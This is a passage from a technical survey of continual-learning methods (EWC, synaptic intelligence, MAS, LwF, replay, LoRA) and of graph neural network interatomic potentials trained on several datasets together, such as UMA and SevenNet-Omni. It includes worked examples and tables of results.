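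Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, judge a weight's importance by how much its movements lowered the loss while the network was learning A. To first order, a step that changes weight $i$ by $\Delta\theta_i(t)$ lowers the loss by $-g_i(t)\,\Delta\theta_i(t)$. Synaptic intelligence (SI) sums these contributions along the whole training path and divides by the squared distance the weight travelled:

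$$\omega_i=-\sum_t g_i(t)\,\Delta\theta_i(t),\qquad \Omega_i=\frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2+\xi}.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the total change in the weight over training on A, and $\xi$ is a small damping constant that prevents division by zero. Training on B then minimizes B's loss plus the penalty $c\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$. After each further dataset, SI adds the new importance values to the old ones and moves the anchor $\theta^*$ to the latest weights. SI stores the same two values per weight as EWC with a single penalty, plus the running sum $\omega_i$ during training.

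In the two-weight example, suppose training on A starts at (0, 2) and takes very small steps to (1, 0). Moving $w_1$ lowers A's loss by 5, and moving $w_2$ lowers it by 0.2. SI divides each decrease by the squared distance that weight moved, 1 and 4, which gives 5 and 0.05, half the curvatures of 10 and 0.1. SI's penalty has no factor of ½, so with $c=1$ and no damping it equals A's loss, as EWC's penalty does at $\lambda=1$.

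Training uses gradients from random batches, and Zenke and colleagues note that this usually makes the sum too large. They therefore set $c$ below 1 in most experiments, for instance to 0.1 for digits with shuffled pixels. On that test, SI did about as well as EWC.

The empirical Fisher shrinks to zero when the network fits every example perfectly. SI has a theoretical advantage here because it collects its information earlier, while the gradients are still large. It also needs no separate pass over A's data, although EWC can avoid that pass too by reusing Adam's squared gradients, as Li and colleagues do.

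SI has to run from the start of training on A, so it cannot protect a network that someone else has already trained. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory Aware Synapses* that it also tends to undervalue weights that were good from the start. If $w_1$ had started at 0.9 instead of 0, moving it would have lowered the loss by 0.05 over a squared distance of 0.01. With $\xi=0.1$, a common setting, its importance would be 0.45 instead of 5. With $\xi=0.001$ it would be 4.5, so the damping constant $\xi$ needs checking when training starts from a pretrained network.

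The gradients that SI sums while learning later datasets can include or exclude the gradient of the penalty. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) excluded it so that the importance values would reflect only the new data, but found that this made no noticeable difference.

### Memory aware synapses

Memory aware synapses (MAS), the method that Aljundi and colleagues propose, uses neither the loss nor the labels. It measures how much the network's output $F(x)$ changes when a weight changes:

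$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert F(x_k;\theta)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right| .$$

The penalty has the same form as SI's. Using the squared length of the output requires only one gradient computation per example, however many outputs the network has. In principle, this undervalues a weight that affects only outputs near zero, because the derivative of a square is close to zero there. However, average forgetting was nearly the same in two experiments with flowers as the old dataset, at 0.50 points with the squared length and 0.51 with a separate gradient for every output.

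MAS can run on any trained network with any suitable inputs, including unlabelled ones that arrive once the network is in use. Aljundi and colleagues tested this on a sequence of eight image datasets that began with flowers. They computed the flower importance values from a single species, as if users photographed only that one. Accuracy fell by 2% on that species and by 8% on flowers as a whole. The weights that mattered only to other flowers were free to change for later datasets, and accuracy on the last dataset rose from 69% to 84%.

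MAS is therefore the natural weight penalty when A's labels are no longer available but similar inputs are. Its importance values do not estimate curvature, so no theory suggests how strong the penalty should be.

### Online EWC

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, adopt Huszár's single penalty and add a decay factor $\gamma$ below 1. After dataset $k$, the stored Fisher values become

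$$F^*_k=\gamma F^*_{k-1}+F_k ,$$

and training on the next dataset uses $\gamma F^*_k$ as the stiffness, centred on the latest weights. This is online EWC, which takes no more memory than Huszár's version.

The decay addresses EWC's declining ability to learn new datasets. If every dataset adds the same Fisher values and $\gamma=0.9$, the stored total levels off at 10 times the values for one dataset. In the earlier example with 100 fixed features, the network could then always remove about 92% of its error on a new pattern, instead of a steadily shrinking share. However, old datasets gradually lose their protection. A dataset learned ten datasets ago keeps only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of its original weight in the total.

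Huszár argues that moving the centre of the penalty avoids counting old datasets twice, which is true for quadratic losses. Schwarz and colleagues object that in a real network nothing then holds the weights near the values that suited the oldest datasets, so the network forgets more of those datasets. Separate penalties may therefore be better for a short sequence in which every dataset matters equally, while online EWC suits a long one in which recent data matters most.

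### Learning without forgetting

A network can change its weights a great deal and still give the same answers. Learning without forgetting (LwF), which Li and Hoiem introduced in *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), therefore penalises changes in the answers:

1. Run B's inputs through the old network and record its output probabilities for A's classes.
2. Add a new output layer for B and train it briefly with the shared layers frozen. This warm-up helps only slightly.
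3. Train the whole network on B's labels, with a second loss that keeps its answers for A's classes close to the recorded ones.

The second loss, called a distillation loss, is

$$-\sum_{o} p^{T}_{\text{old}}(o\mid x)\,\log p^{T}_{\text{new}}(o\mid x),$$

where $o$ runs over A's classes and $x$ over B's inputs. $T$ is a temperature that divides the logits before the network converts them into probabilities. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at $T=1$, but 88% and 12% at $T=2$. The higher temperature makes the old network's view of the less likely classes count for more. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) uses $T=2$ and gives the two losses equal weight.

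LwF needs only the recorded outputs or a copy of the old network, and none of A's data. But it controls the network's behaviour only on B's inputs, so it depends on those inputs resembling A's. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) found that LwF could do worse than plain sequential training when the inputs differed. On digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task, with a separate output layer per task, LwF ended at 69.8% average accuracy, against 81.8% for plain sequential training. Errors can also accumulate over a long sequence, because each network is trained to match the previous one's outputs, including its mistakes.

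Aljundi and colleagues compared all these penalties on pairs of image datasets, starting from a pretrained network. These are averages over their four pairs.

| Method | Drop on the old dataset (points) | Accuracy on the new dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 9.6 | 55.4 |
| LwF | 2.8 | 54.2 |
| SI | 1.7 | 53.6 |
| EWC | 1.2 | 53.4 |
| MAS | 0.8 | 53.1 |

All the methods removed most of the forgetting but lost one to two points on the new dataset. Methods that forgot less also learned less, so much of the difference between them may come from how strongly each penalty was set rather than how well it identified the important weights.

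### Replay

Replay stores some of A's examples in a buffer and mixes them into the batches while the network learns B. It doesn't need importance values, because the loss on the stored examples replaces a penalty.

The simplest way to fill the buffer is at random. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, kept 100 random examples of each class after training on each dataset. Another method, called herding, picks examples one at a time so that the average of their features stays as close as possible to the average for the whole class. If the buffer's total size is fixed, each class gets less space as new classes arrive, and the examples picked last are removed first. If the data arrives as a stream without clear boundaries, reservoir sampling keeps the buffer representative. Once a buffer of $M$ examples is full, the $n$th example enters with probability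 $M/n$ and replaces a random one.

At each step, van de Ven and colleagues drew as many examples from the buffer as from the new dataset. They weighted the new loss by $1/N$ and the replay loss by $1-1/N$, where $N$ is the number of datasets so far. The two losses have equal weight during training on the second dataset, and by the fifth the replay loss has four times the weight of the new loss.

Replay works because it restores the gradient that sequential training lacks. Write $\hat g_A$ for the gradient on the replayed examples. With equal weights, a step changes the network's weights by $-\eta(g_B+\hat g_A)$, and to first order A's loss changes by

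$$\Delta L_A\approx-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B-\eta\,g_A\cdot\hat g_A .$$

If the buffer represents A well, the last term is about $-\eta\lVert g_A\rVert^2$, which always lowers A's loss. This term is close to zero when training on B begins and grows in magnitude as the weights leave A's minimum. In the two-weight example, replay takes the same steps as EWC with $\lambda=1$ and ends at the joint solution.

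Unlike EWC, replay does not assume that A's loss is quadratic with a diagonal Hessian. In the earlier example where A's loss depended only on the sum of two weights, EWC blocked a harmless move to (1, −1). Replay would allow it, because the loss on the stored examples does not rise during the move.

The main weakness of replay is overfitting to the buffer. In van de Ven and colleagues' digit experiments, the buffer held 200 images during training on the second dataset. With 2,000 steps and 128 replayed images per step, the network saw each stored image about 1,280 times. It can fit those images perfectly while its accuracy on the rest of A declines.

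More elaborate uses of the buffer have not helped much. A-GEM changes the new data's gradient only when it conflicts with the replay gradient, and then removes the conflicting part, much as PCGrad does. Plain replay beat A-GEM in every comparison that van de Ven and colleagues ran. A likely reason is that A-GEM is designed only to keep the loss on old examples from rising, not to lower it once it has risen.

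A replay buffer often takes less memory than a penalty. For the digits, 1,000 images at one byte per pixel take 0.8 MB, while EWC's two extra values for each of the network's 478,000 weights take 3.8 MB. The 56 GB that EWC needs for a model with 7 billion weights would hold roughly 14 billion tokens of plain text, at four bytes per token. People therefore usually choose a penalty over replay because they can't use the old data, not to save memory.

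If storing examples is forbidden, a second network can learn to generate imitations of them. This worked well for digits but poorly for photographs, as the figures below show. Schwarz and colleagues point out that it also moves the problem to the generator, which can forget too.

### Freezing and separate modules

Freezing a weight means not updating it during training. If all the shared layers are frozen and each dataset has its own output layer, later training cannot affect performance on earlier datasets. However, B can then use only the features the network already has. Freezing just the early layers is a common compromise, since these usually detect simple patterns that many datasets share. Van de Ven and colleagues pretrained the early layers of an image network on ten classes and froze them before training on 100 others. For every method they compared, freezing these layers worked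 at least as well as continuing to train them.

Separate modules give each dataset its own trainable weights. Progressive networks add a complete new column of layers for each dataset, freeze the earlier columns, and feed their features into the new one. This prevents forgetting, but Schwarz and colleagues note that the network's size grows with the square of the number of datasets. Learning a new dataset also cannot improve performance on an old one.

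Schwarz and colleagues' system keeps the network size fixed. A temporary column learns each new task without restriction, and a permanent network then learns to imitate it while online EWC limits forgetting of earlier tasks.

When the task is known, a method that shares weights should at least beat the important baseline of completely separate networks with the same total size. Van de Ven and colleagues divided a fixed number of trainable weights among ten small networks, one for each group of ten image classes. These averaged 76.8%, slightly better than a single large network with EWC (76.3%) or replay (76.4%). LwF reached 78.6%.

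### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper kind of module. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\rho BA,\qquad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{\text{in}}},\quad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}}\times r}.$$

In this formula $A$ and $B$ are matrices, not datasets, and $\rho$ is a fixed scale. The rank $r$ limits the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the layer's output.

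A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. With $r=8$, the two thin matrices have $8\times4{,}096$ weights each, or 65,536 in total, which is 0.39% of the full matrix. At 32 bits per weight, they take up 0.26 MB instead of 67 MB. They would have as many weights as the full matrix only at a rank of 2,048.

There are three ways to use LoRA on a sequence of datasets, and they have very different effects on forgetting:

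- Keep a separate adapter for each dataset and switch to the right one when the network is in use. The old adapters never change, so nothing is forgotten, but someone has to know which dataset each input belongs to.
- Keep training the same adapter. The total correction then has rank 8 at most, however many datasets it has to serve, and each new dataset can overwrite the last.
- After each dataset, add the correction to the main matrix and start a new adapter. After 100 datasets the total correction can have a rank of up to 800. But every merge changes the weights that the old datasets rely on, so this can cause forgetting too.

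A low-rank update can therefore still cause forgetting. The low rank limits the number of directions in which the matrix can change, but the old loss may curve most in those directions.

### Three settings

Results for these methods seemed contradictory until researchers began to separate experiments by what the network must infer at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias describe three such settings, using split MNIST as their standard example. In split MNIST, a network learns handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on.

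- **Task-incremental:** the task is known. Told that an image shows a 2 or a 3, the network decides which.
- **Domain-incremental:** the task is unknown, but the possible answers are always the same and only the inputs change. The network decides whether the image shows the first or the second digit of its pair, without knowing the pair.
- **Class-incremental:** the network must tell all the classes apart, including classes it never saw together. It decides which of the ten digits the image shows.

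Van de Ven and colleagues later repeated the comparison with more methods. These are their average accuracies on split MNIST after all five pairs.

| Method | Task known (%) | Only the input changes (%) | Classes must be told apart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| SI | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Replay, 100 examples per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
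| Generated replay | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

All the methods do well when the task is known. In the third setting, the weight penalties are barely better than plain training, whose 19.9% is about what a network would score if it recognised only the last two digits. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this, because in the original comparison van de Ven and Tolias chose the penalty strengths on the test set, which favours the penalties, and EWC still reached only 20.0%. They also found that replay beat every weight penalty in this setting even when it stored only one example of each class.

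Results in the second setting depend on the data. On digits with shuffled pixels, van de Ven and Tolias measured 94.3% accuracy for EWC and 95.3% for SI, against 78.5% for plain training. Penalties work less well on Split MNIST, probably because very different digits share the same two outputs. Kwapong found fast forgetting in that arrangement.

Harder images lower all the scores in the third setting. On 100 classes of small photographs, learned ten at a time, EWC scored 8.2%, plain training 7.7%, replay 37.6% and joint training 49.8%. Generated replay scored only 9.7%, because the generator could not produce convincing photographs.

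### Why weight penalties fail on new classes

While the network learns 2 and 3, it is never trained to tell them apart from 0 and 1. It has learned features that separate 0 from 1 and is now learning features that separate 2 from 3, but these features need not separate 1 from 2. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that penalties fail in the third setting because even perfectly preserving the old distinctions would not teach the network to distinguish old classes from new ones.

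Because every new label is a 2 or a 3, the network can also lower its loss by raising those two outputs regardless of the image. It then classifies an image of a 1 as a 2 or a 3.

EWC does little to prevent this. For the weight that connects feature $h_j$ to the output for class $o$, the Fisher value is the average of $p_o(1-p_o)h_j^2$ over the old images. After the network has learned 0 and 1, it assigns almost no probability to those images being a 2, so $p_2$ is close to zero and so is the Fisher value. EWC therefore barely penalizes changes to the weights that must increase when the network trains on 2 and 3.

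The exact posterior would give low probability to weights that classify a 1 as a 2. The quadratic penalty doesn't capture this, because the loss from that error appears only far from the old weights.

Replay solves the problem directly by putting images of the digits 1 and 2 in the same batch. The alternative is to compare the classes when the network is in use. One method trains a small generative model for each class separately and picks the class whose model fits the input best. It stores no old examples, and training on later classes cannot change earlier models. In tests by van de Ven and colleagues, it reached 93.8% accuracy on split MNIST and 46.8% on the photographs, close to the 49.8% that joint training reached on the photographs.

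### A hundred tasks in a language model

*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on a much longer sequence, training a language model on 100 sets of questions and answers in turn. It uses three collections: random pairs of symbols, invented facts, and real questions that the model could not already answer. The model could not keep old examples and received no label showing which set a question came from.

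One study combined replay, an output penalty and a weight penalty with two ways of using LoRA. For replay, a frozen copy of the previous model generated 300 examples imitating earlier training data before training began on each new dataset. The output penalty followed Learning without Forgetting (LwF), and the weight penalty was either online elastic weight consolidation (EWC) or synaptic intelligence (SI). The model used either the same LoRA adapter throughout or a new one for each dataset, which was merged into the model after training on that dataset.

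Testing every combination on all 100 sets would have taken a lot of compute, so the search started with 90 configurations and kept the best 45 after 10 sets, 23 after 20 and 10 after 50. No method used alone reached the 50-set stage.

| Training | Average accuracy on all 100 sets at the end (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain sequential fine-tuning | 1.2 |
| Best single method | 8.1 |
| All three protections with merged LoRA | 34.9 |

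Generated replay and merged LoRA helped most, and their combined gain was larger than the sum of their separate gains. This makes sense if merging provides room for new facts while replay keeps the merges from erasing old ones. Even so, the best combination forgot most of what it had learned. The test used the same questions as training, so the results measure memorisation and may not predict how well a model retains more general skills. They also don't show how much a buffer of real examples would have helped.

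### A practical test on children's speech

Privacy law can make replay impossible. Ahadzi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR*, cite European and American rules that require children's data to be deleted once it has served its purpose. They tested EWC and SI on Whisper small, a pretrained speech recogniser, using recordings of American pupils in grades 3 to 5 talking to a virtual tutor. They divided 146 hours of speech from 567 children into ten batches and trained on them in sequence. Some children from earlier batches returned in later ones, so the speakers changed gradually.

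| Training | Word error rate after batch 1 (%) | Word error rate after batch 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 21.42 | 22.27 |
| EWC | 21.42 | 21.11 |
| SI | 21.42 | 21.30 |

Compared with plain fine-tuning, EWC lowers the final error rates by 5.21% and SI lowers them by 4.36%. Ahadzi and colleagues conclude that both methods reduce forgetting, and recommend trying SI first because it is faster.

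The table supports a more modest conclusion, that the penalties mainly stopped further training from doing harm and the models learned little from the new speech. Stopping after the first batch would have given an error rate of 21.42%, 0.85 points better than plain fine-tuning on all ten. That accounts for most of EWC's 1.16-point advantage. The other nine batches improved the EWC model by only 0.31 points and the SI model by 0.12, and the EWC model's error rate did not change after batch 5.

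It is also unclear whether forgetting caused the harm. The test set contains only children who are in none of the training batches, and the study did not retest the model on speakers from earlier batches. Overfitting to each new batch could also have raised the error rate. Training on all ten batches together would have shown how much improvement was possible. Ahadzi and colleagues acknowledge that the batches were very similar, so this was an easy test of either method.

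### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on whether any old data is available, and then on whether the task will be known when the network is in use. EWC and SI require importance values computed before the old data is deleted. Without these values, LwF is still possible, and so is MAS if unlabelled inputs like the old ones keep arriving.

| Old data | Task known at use? | Memory budget | What to try first |
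|---|---|---|---|
| All available | Yes or no | Room for all the data | Joint training |
| Partly available | Yes | Room for a buffer | Replay, compared with a separate adapter for each dataset |
| Partly available | No | Room for a buffer | Replay, even with only a few examples per class |
| Gone | Yes | Can grow with each dataset | A frozen network with a separate module or LoRA adapter for each dataset |
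| Gone | Yes | Fixed, two extra values per weight | EWC or SI; online EWC for a long sequence |
| Gone | Yes | Fixed, one copy of the old network | LwF, if the new inputs resemble the old ones |
| Gone | No, but the possible answers stay the same | Fixed | LwF if the inputs are similar, a weight penalty if they are not; add generated replay if the generator is good |
| Gone | No, and new classes keep arriving | Room for generative models | A generative model for each class, or generated replay; not a weight penalty alone |

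## Graph neural networks trained on many datasets together

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as papers joined by citations or atoms joined to nearby atoms. A graph neural network (GNN) processes a graph by message passing, in which each layer combines every node's numbers with those of its neighbours.

### Message passing

A simple example is a chain of three papers, with A linked to B and B linked to C, whose values start at 6, 0 and 0. If each layer replaces a paper's value with the average of its own value and its neighbours' values, the values are 3, 2 and 0 after one layer and 2.5, 1.67 and 1 after two. C's value now contains some information about A, although the two are not directly linked. After many layers, all three values approach 1.71, and the papers become impossible to tell apart.

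In a real network, each node has a whole list of numbers, and the layers also contain learned weights. The graph convolutional network, a common design, computes

$$H^{(\ell+1)}=\sigma\bigl(\hat A\,H^{(\ell)}\,W^{(\ell)}\bigr).$$

$H^{(\ell)}$ has one row of numbers per node, $\hat A$ mixes each row with the rows of neighbouring nodes, $W^{(\ell)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The size of $W^{(\ell)}$ doesn't depend on the number of nodes, so the same weights can be used for a molecule of 20 atoms or a network of a million papers.

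### Why graph datasets are hard to mix

Node features often differ between datasets. One dataset may describe a paper by the words it contains, and another a customer by past purchases. Compressing both descriptions to the same length lets one network process them, but the tenth number still means something different in each dataset.

Graphs also differ in how often links join nodes of the same class. *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists this figure as 81% for Cora, a citation graph, and 12% for Texas, a small graph of web pages. Averaging over neighbours makes the classes easier to separate in Cora and harder in Texas, so weights that suit one graph may not suit the other.

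Datasets of atomic structures all use the same inputs, the element and position of each atom, but their labels can conflict. Chemists usually calculate energies with density functional theory (DFT), a family of approximations to quantum mechanics, and different fields prefer different versions. Two datasets can therefore give different energies for the same arrangement of atoms. A GNN trained to reproduce these calculations is called an interatomic potential. It predicts the total energy and the force on each atom in under a second, while DFT can take hours.

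### UMA: five datasets in one network

Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, describe a family of interatomic potentials that Meta trained on nearly 500 million structures from five datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Structures (millions) | Average atoms | Sampling ratio | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMat24 | Inorganic materials | 100.8 | 19 | 4 | 39.8% |
| OMol25 | Molecules | 75.9 | 52 | 4 | 29.9% |
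| OC20++ | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 229.1 | 77 | 1 | 22.6% |
| OMC25 | Molecular crystals | 24.9 | 130 | 2 | 4.9% |
| ODAC25 | Porous metal–organic frameworks | 28.5 | 178 | 1 | 2.8% |

The last column assumes that each ratio multiplies the dataset's size. This fits the paper's totals of over 30 billion atoms in the datasets and about 50 billion in one pass through the training data. Without the ratios, the catalyst data would supply half of the draws. The ratios also favour datasets with small structures. Measured in atoms, the catalyst data still supplies about a third of each pass and OMat24 only 15%.

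UMA takes a dataset identifier as an input to resolve the contradictory labels. Each dataset has its own random vector. The network combines this vector with the structure's electric charge and spin, then adds the result to every atom's features at every layer. A user chooses which dataset's version of DFT the model imitates.

Most of the disagreement between datasets can be removed before training. A raw DFT energy consists largely of the energies of the separate atoms, which depend heavily on the version of DFT. Wood and colleagues therefore use the referenced energy

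$$E_{\text{ref}}=E_{\text{DFT}}-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(E_{i,\text{DFT}}-\Delta H_{f,i}\right),$$

where $E_{i,\text{DFT}}$ is the energy of atom $i$ on its own, calculated with the same settings as the whole structure, and $\Delta H_{f,i}$ is its heat of formation from a standard table. Suppose one version of DFT gives a molecule an energy of −100 and its separate atoms a total of −95, while another gives −210 and −205.2. The raw energies differ by 110. After subtracting the atoms they are −5 and −4.8, and the heats of formation add the same amount to both. The dataset input then only has to account for the remaining 0.2. This allowed the first UMA models to use a single energy output for all five datasets.

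### A mixture of linear experts

The small and medium UMA models replace each main weight matrix with a weighted sum of several matrices, called experts:

$$y=\sum_k \alpha_k\,(W_k x)=W^{*}x,\qquad W^{*}=\sum_k\alpha_k W_k .$$

The coefficients $\alpha_k$ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A small network computes them from the dataset label, the mix of elements, the charge and the spin. If two experts have weights of 2 and 6, coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 give an effective weight of 2.4, and coefficients of 0.25 and 0.75 give 5. Each dataset can therefore have its own effective weights, even though all the datasets train the same experts.

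The coefficients don't depend on the positions of the atoms. Atoms move during a simulation but their elements stay the same, so the program can compute $W^{*}$ once and then run a network no larger than one without experts. UMA-S, the small model, has 150 million weights but uses only 6 million for any one structure. Most mixtures of experts in language models pick a few nonlinear experts for each input. Wood and colleagues avoided this because sudden switches between experts would make the energy jump, and it has to vary smoothly as atoms move.

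### Small and large networks compared

Small networks without experts always did worse when trained on all the datasets than when trained on just one. With experts, UMA-S did about as well as the single-dataset networks. Increasing the number of experts from one to eight lowered the loss considerably, increasing it to 32 helped less, and increasing it to 128 hardly helped at all.

Wood and colleagues trained UMA-L, a network of 700 million weights without experts, on several datasets together and compared it with networks of the same size trained on one dataset each. UMA-L had lower errors on nearly everything except the forces in molecules. The single-dataset networks often overfitted the forces, which UMA-L did not.

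Most of the interference in the small networks therefore seems to come from a shortage of capacity. If the datasets were inherently incompatible, a larger network with the same inputs should have shown interference too. The experts also let the weights vary with the dataset, so their benefit may not come from capacity alone, but UMA-L gained from mixing datasets without experts. However, UMA-L is slower, processing a system of 1,000 atoms 1.6 times per second, compared with 16 for UMA-S.

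Adding experts also helped less as the networks grew. At moderate sizes, a network with eight experts matched one without experts that had about 2.5 times as many active weights. At 700 million active weights, the experts made little difference, and Wood and colleagues suspect that the amount of data had become the limiting factor.

The comparison of small networks slightly favors joint training, because only the joint network had experts. In a separate test, adding eight experts to a small network trained on OMol25 alone improved its results by about 10% on average. Single-dataset baselines with experts would probably have beaten UMA-S on some datasets.

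Results for individual datasets are also mixed. The table compares UMA-S with small networks trained only on OMol25 or only on OMC25 (lower values are better).

| Test error | Single dataset | UMA-S |
|---|---|---|
| Biomolecules (meV per atom) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Electrolytes (meV per atom) | 3.52 | 3.80 |
| Metal complexes (meV per atom) | 2.86 | 3.07 |
| Anions (meV per atom) | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Molecular crystals (meV per atom) | 1.05 | 0.91 |
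| Lattice energy of molecular crystals (kJ/mol) | 6.18 | 2.69 |

Across ten groups of molecules, UMA-S had the larger energy error in six and the larger force error in seven, although most of the differences were small. Results on molecular crystals improved a great deal. OMC25, the molecular crystal dataset, is the smallest of the five and covers only 12 elements. Its crystals are made of molecules, so OMol25 is an obvious source of useful extra data.

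### How much the datasets share inside UMA

The expert coefficients roughly show how UMA-S divides its capacity. Wood and colleagues found that many experts active for the catalyst data were also active for inorganic materials. Most experts active for the molecules were active only for them, but a few were also active for the molecular crystals.

Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, measured the separation directly. They computed UMA-S's internal features for the same atoms under each dataset label, then tested how well a linear map could turn one set of features into another. An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an error near 1 means the map recovers almost nothing. The average error was 0.49 when they started from the features for inorganic materials, which were the best starting point.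 It was 0.31 for four separate networks of another design, MACE, each trained on a different materials dataset.

Changing the dataset label in UMA-S altered the features more than training a new MACE network on different data did, partly because the MACE datasets were all similar. But DPA-3.1, which was trained on 31 datasets and has one shared network with a separate output for each, had features about as consistent as those of the MACE networks. The experts in UMA-S evidently reduce interference partly by keeping the datasets apart, and this may limit how much training on one dataset improves predictions on the others.

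A March 2026 update, UMA-S-1.2, goes further in this direction, with 64 experts, a separate output for each dataset, and several additional training datasets. Compared with version 1.1, its energy error fell from 20.2 to 17.4 meV per atom on a test of inorganic materials, and from 73.6 to 44.2 meV on molecules with new compositions. On metal–organic frameworks, however, the error in adsorption energy rose from 289.9 to 302.5 meV and the force error from 13.3 to 15.5 meV/Å. The update gave the framework data a sampling ratio of 2, against 16 for molecules, which may have contributed to the higher errors, but too many other things changed at once to be sure.

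### SevenNet-Omni: keeping the dataset-specific part small

UMA is tested mostly on the kinds of structure that each dataset contains. Many practical problems combine these kinds, such as an organic molecule reacting on a silicon surface. The network then has to apply one dataset's version of DFT to structures that only another dataset contains. Kim, You and colleagues designed SevenNet-Omni for such problems (*Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, 2025) and trained it on 15 datasets with 242 million structures and 13 kinds of calculation.

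They divide the network's parameters into shared ones, $\theta_C$, and dataset-specific ones, $\theta_T$, for each task $T$. (Datasets with identical calculation settings count as one task.) For a structure $G$, the prediction is then

$$f(G;\theta_C,\theta_T)=f(G;\theta_C,0)+\theta_T^{\top}R(G;\theta_C,\theta_T).$$

The first term is a common energy trained on all the datasets. The second is the correction for one task, and $R$ collects the effects of the dataset-specific parameters.

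Many combinations of the two terms fit the training data equally well, but they behave differently on new structures. A crystal dataset contains no information about how its correction should behave on molecules. If the correction is large, its errors on molecules are likely to be large too. Kim and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the dataset-specific parameters only:

$$\frac{\lambda_R}{2}\sum\lvert\theta_T\rvert^2,\qquad \lambda_R=10^{-6}.$$

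A toy example shows why the shared parameters should be exempt from the penalty. Suppose the correct answers for two datasets are 10 and 10.4, and the network predicts each as a shared number plus a dataset-specific correction. Penalising only the corrections gives a shared value of 10.2 and corrections of −0.2 and +0.2. Penalising all three numbers equally, while still fitting both answers, gives a shared value of 6.8 and corrections of 3.2 and 3.6. About a third of each answer is then in the correction, which doesn't transfer between datasets, even though the two answers are nearly the same.

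SevenNet-Omni's penalty pulls the dataset-specific parameters towards zero with equal strength and does not penalize the shared ones, so that the network stores as much as possible of what it learns in the shared parameters. The penalty resembles the one in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which holds the weights that mattered most to earlier data near their old values. Because all the datasets stay in training, SevenNet-Omni's penalty does not need to protect knowledge from earlier data.

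### The bridging set

Even a small correction can be wrong if the training data has no molecules calculated with the crystal dataset's version of DFT. The network then tends to give molecules the energies from the molecular dataset's version instead. Kim and colleagues therefore recalculated about 0.1% of the structures from other datasets with the settings of MPtrj, a crystal dataset. For SevenNet-Omni, this "domain-bridging set" contains 121,000 structures, chosen mostly from datasets where an earlier model trained only on crystals made large force errors.

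The bridging set gives separately collected datasets some inputs in common, which they usually lack. The network also learns directly from this set how two versions of DFT differ on the same atoms.

To test both ideas, Kim and colleagues trained smaller models on MPtrj and SPICE, a dataset of organic molecules calculated with a more expensive version of DFT. They then measured force errors on molecules calculated with MPtrj's version, a combination that neither dataset contains. The results were as follows:

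- A network trained on MPtrj alone had large errors, and every network trained on both datasets did better.
- Penalising only the dataset-specific parameters helped more than penalising all parameters. The smaller the dataset-specific parameters were, the lower the error.
- MPtrj plus the bridging set was not enough without the full SPICE dataset. Adding SPICE lowered the error substantially.
- The bridging set and the selective penalty together gave the lowest error.

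All the joint networks were about equally accurate on ordinary crystals and molecules, so an evaluation with one test set per dataset would have shown no benefit from either method.

The full model kept its accuracy on crystals, scoring 0.849 on a combined benchmark, compared with 0.845 for a model with the same architecture trained only on crystals. It also transferred well to r²SCAN, a more accurate version of DFT for which little data exists. SevenNet-Omni was trained on 1.28 million r²SCAN structures, 0.8% of the number it had from PBE, the standard version of DFT for materials. The table compares its errors against r²SCAN calculations with those of a MACE network trained on largely the same r²SCAN data.

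| Test | SevenNet-Omni, r²SCAN label | MACE, r²SCAN data only | SevenNet-Omni, PBE label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy of crystals (eV/atom) | 0.047 | 0.084 | 0.108 |
| Adsorption on metals (eV) | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.684 |
| Forces in a battery electrolyte (eV/Å) | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Cohesion of molecular crystals (eV/molecule) | 0.190 | 0.270 | 0.103 |

The two networks have different architectures, so mixing datasets may not account for the whole lead over MACE. In the last row, the r²SCAN label does worse than the PBE label even though the reference values come from r²SCAN calculations. The r²SCAN training data contains no molecules, and the bridging set covers only PBE.

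Choosing the wrong dataset label can cause large errors. The big crystal datasets apply an energy correction whenever oxygen occurs with metals such as cobalt or nickel. The correction is meant for oxides, but SevenNet-Omni also learned to apply it to oxygen-containing molecules on pure cobalt and nickel surfaces, and badly mispredicted how strongly the molecules bind. One of its catalyst datasets includes such surfaces without the correction, but the larger crystal datasets seem to have outweighed it. The model gave sensible results with the label for MatPES, a crystal dataset calculated without the correction.

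### PFP's calculation modes

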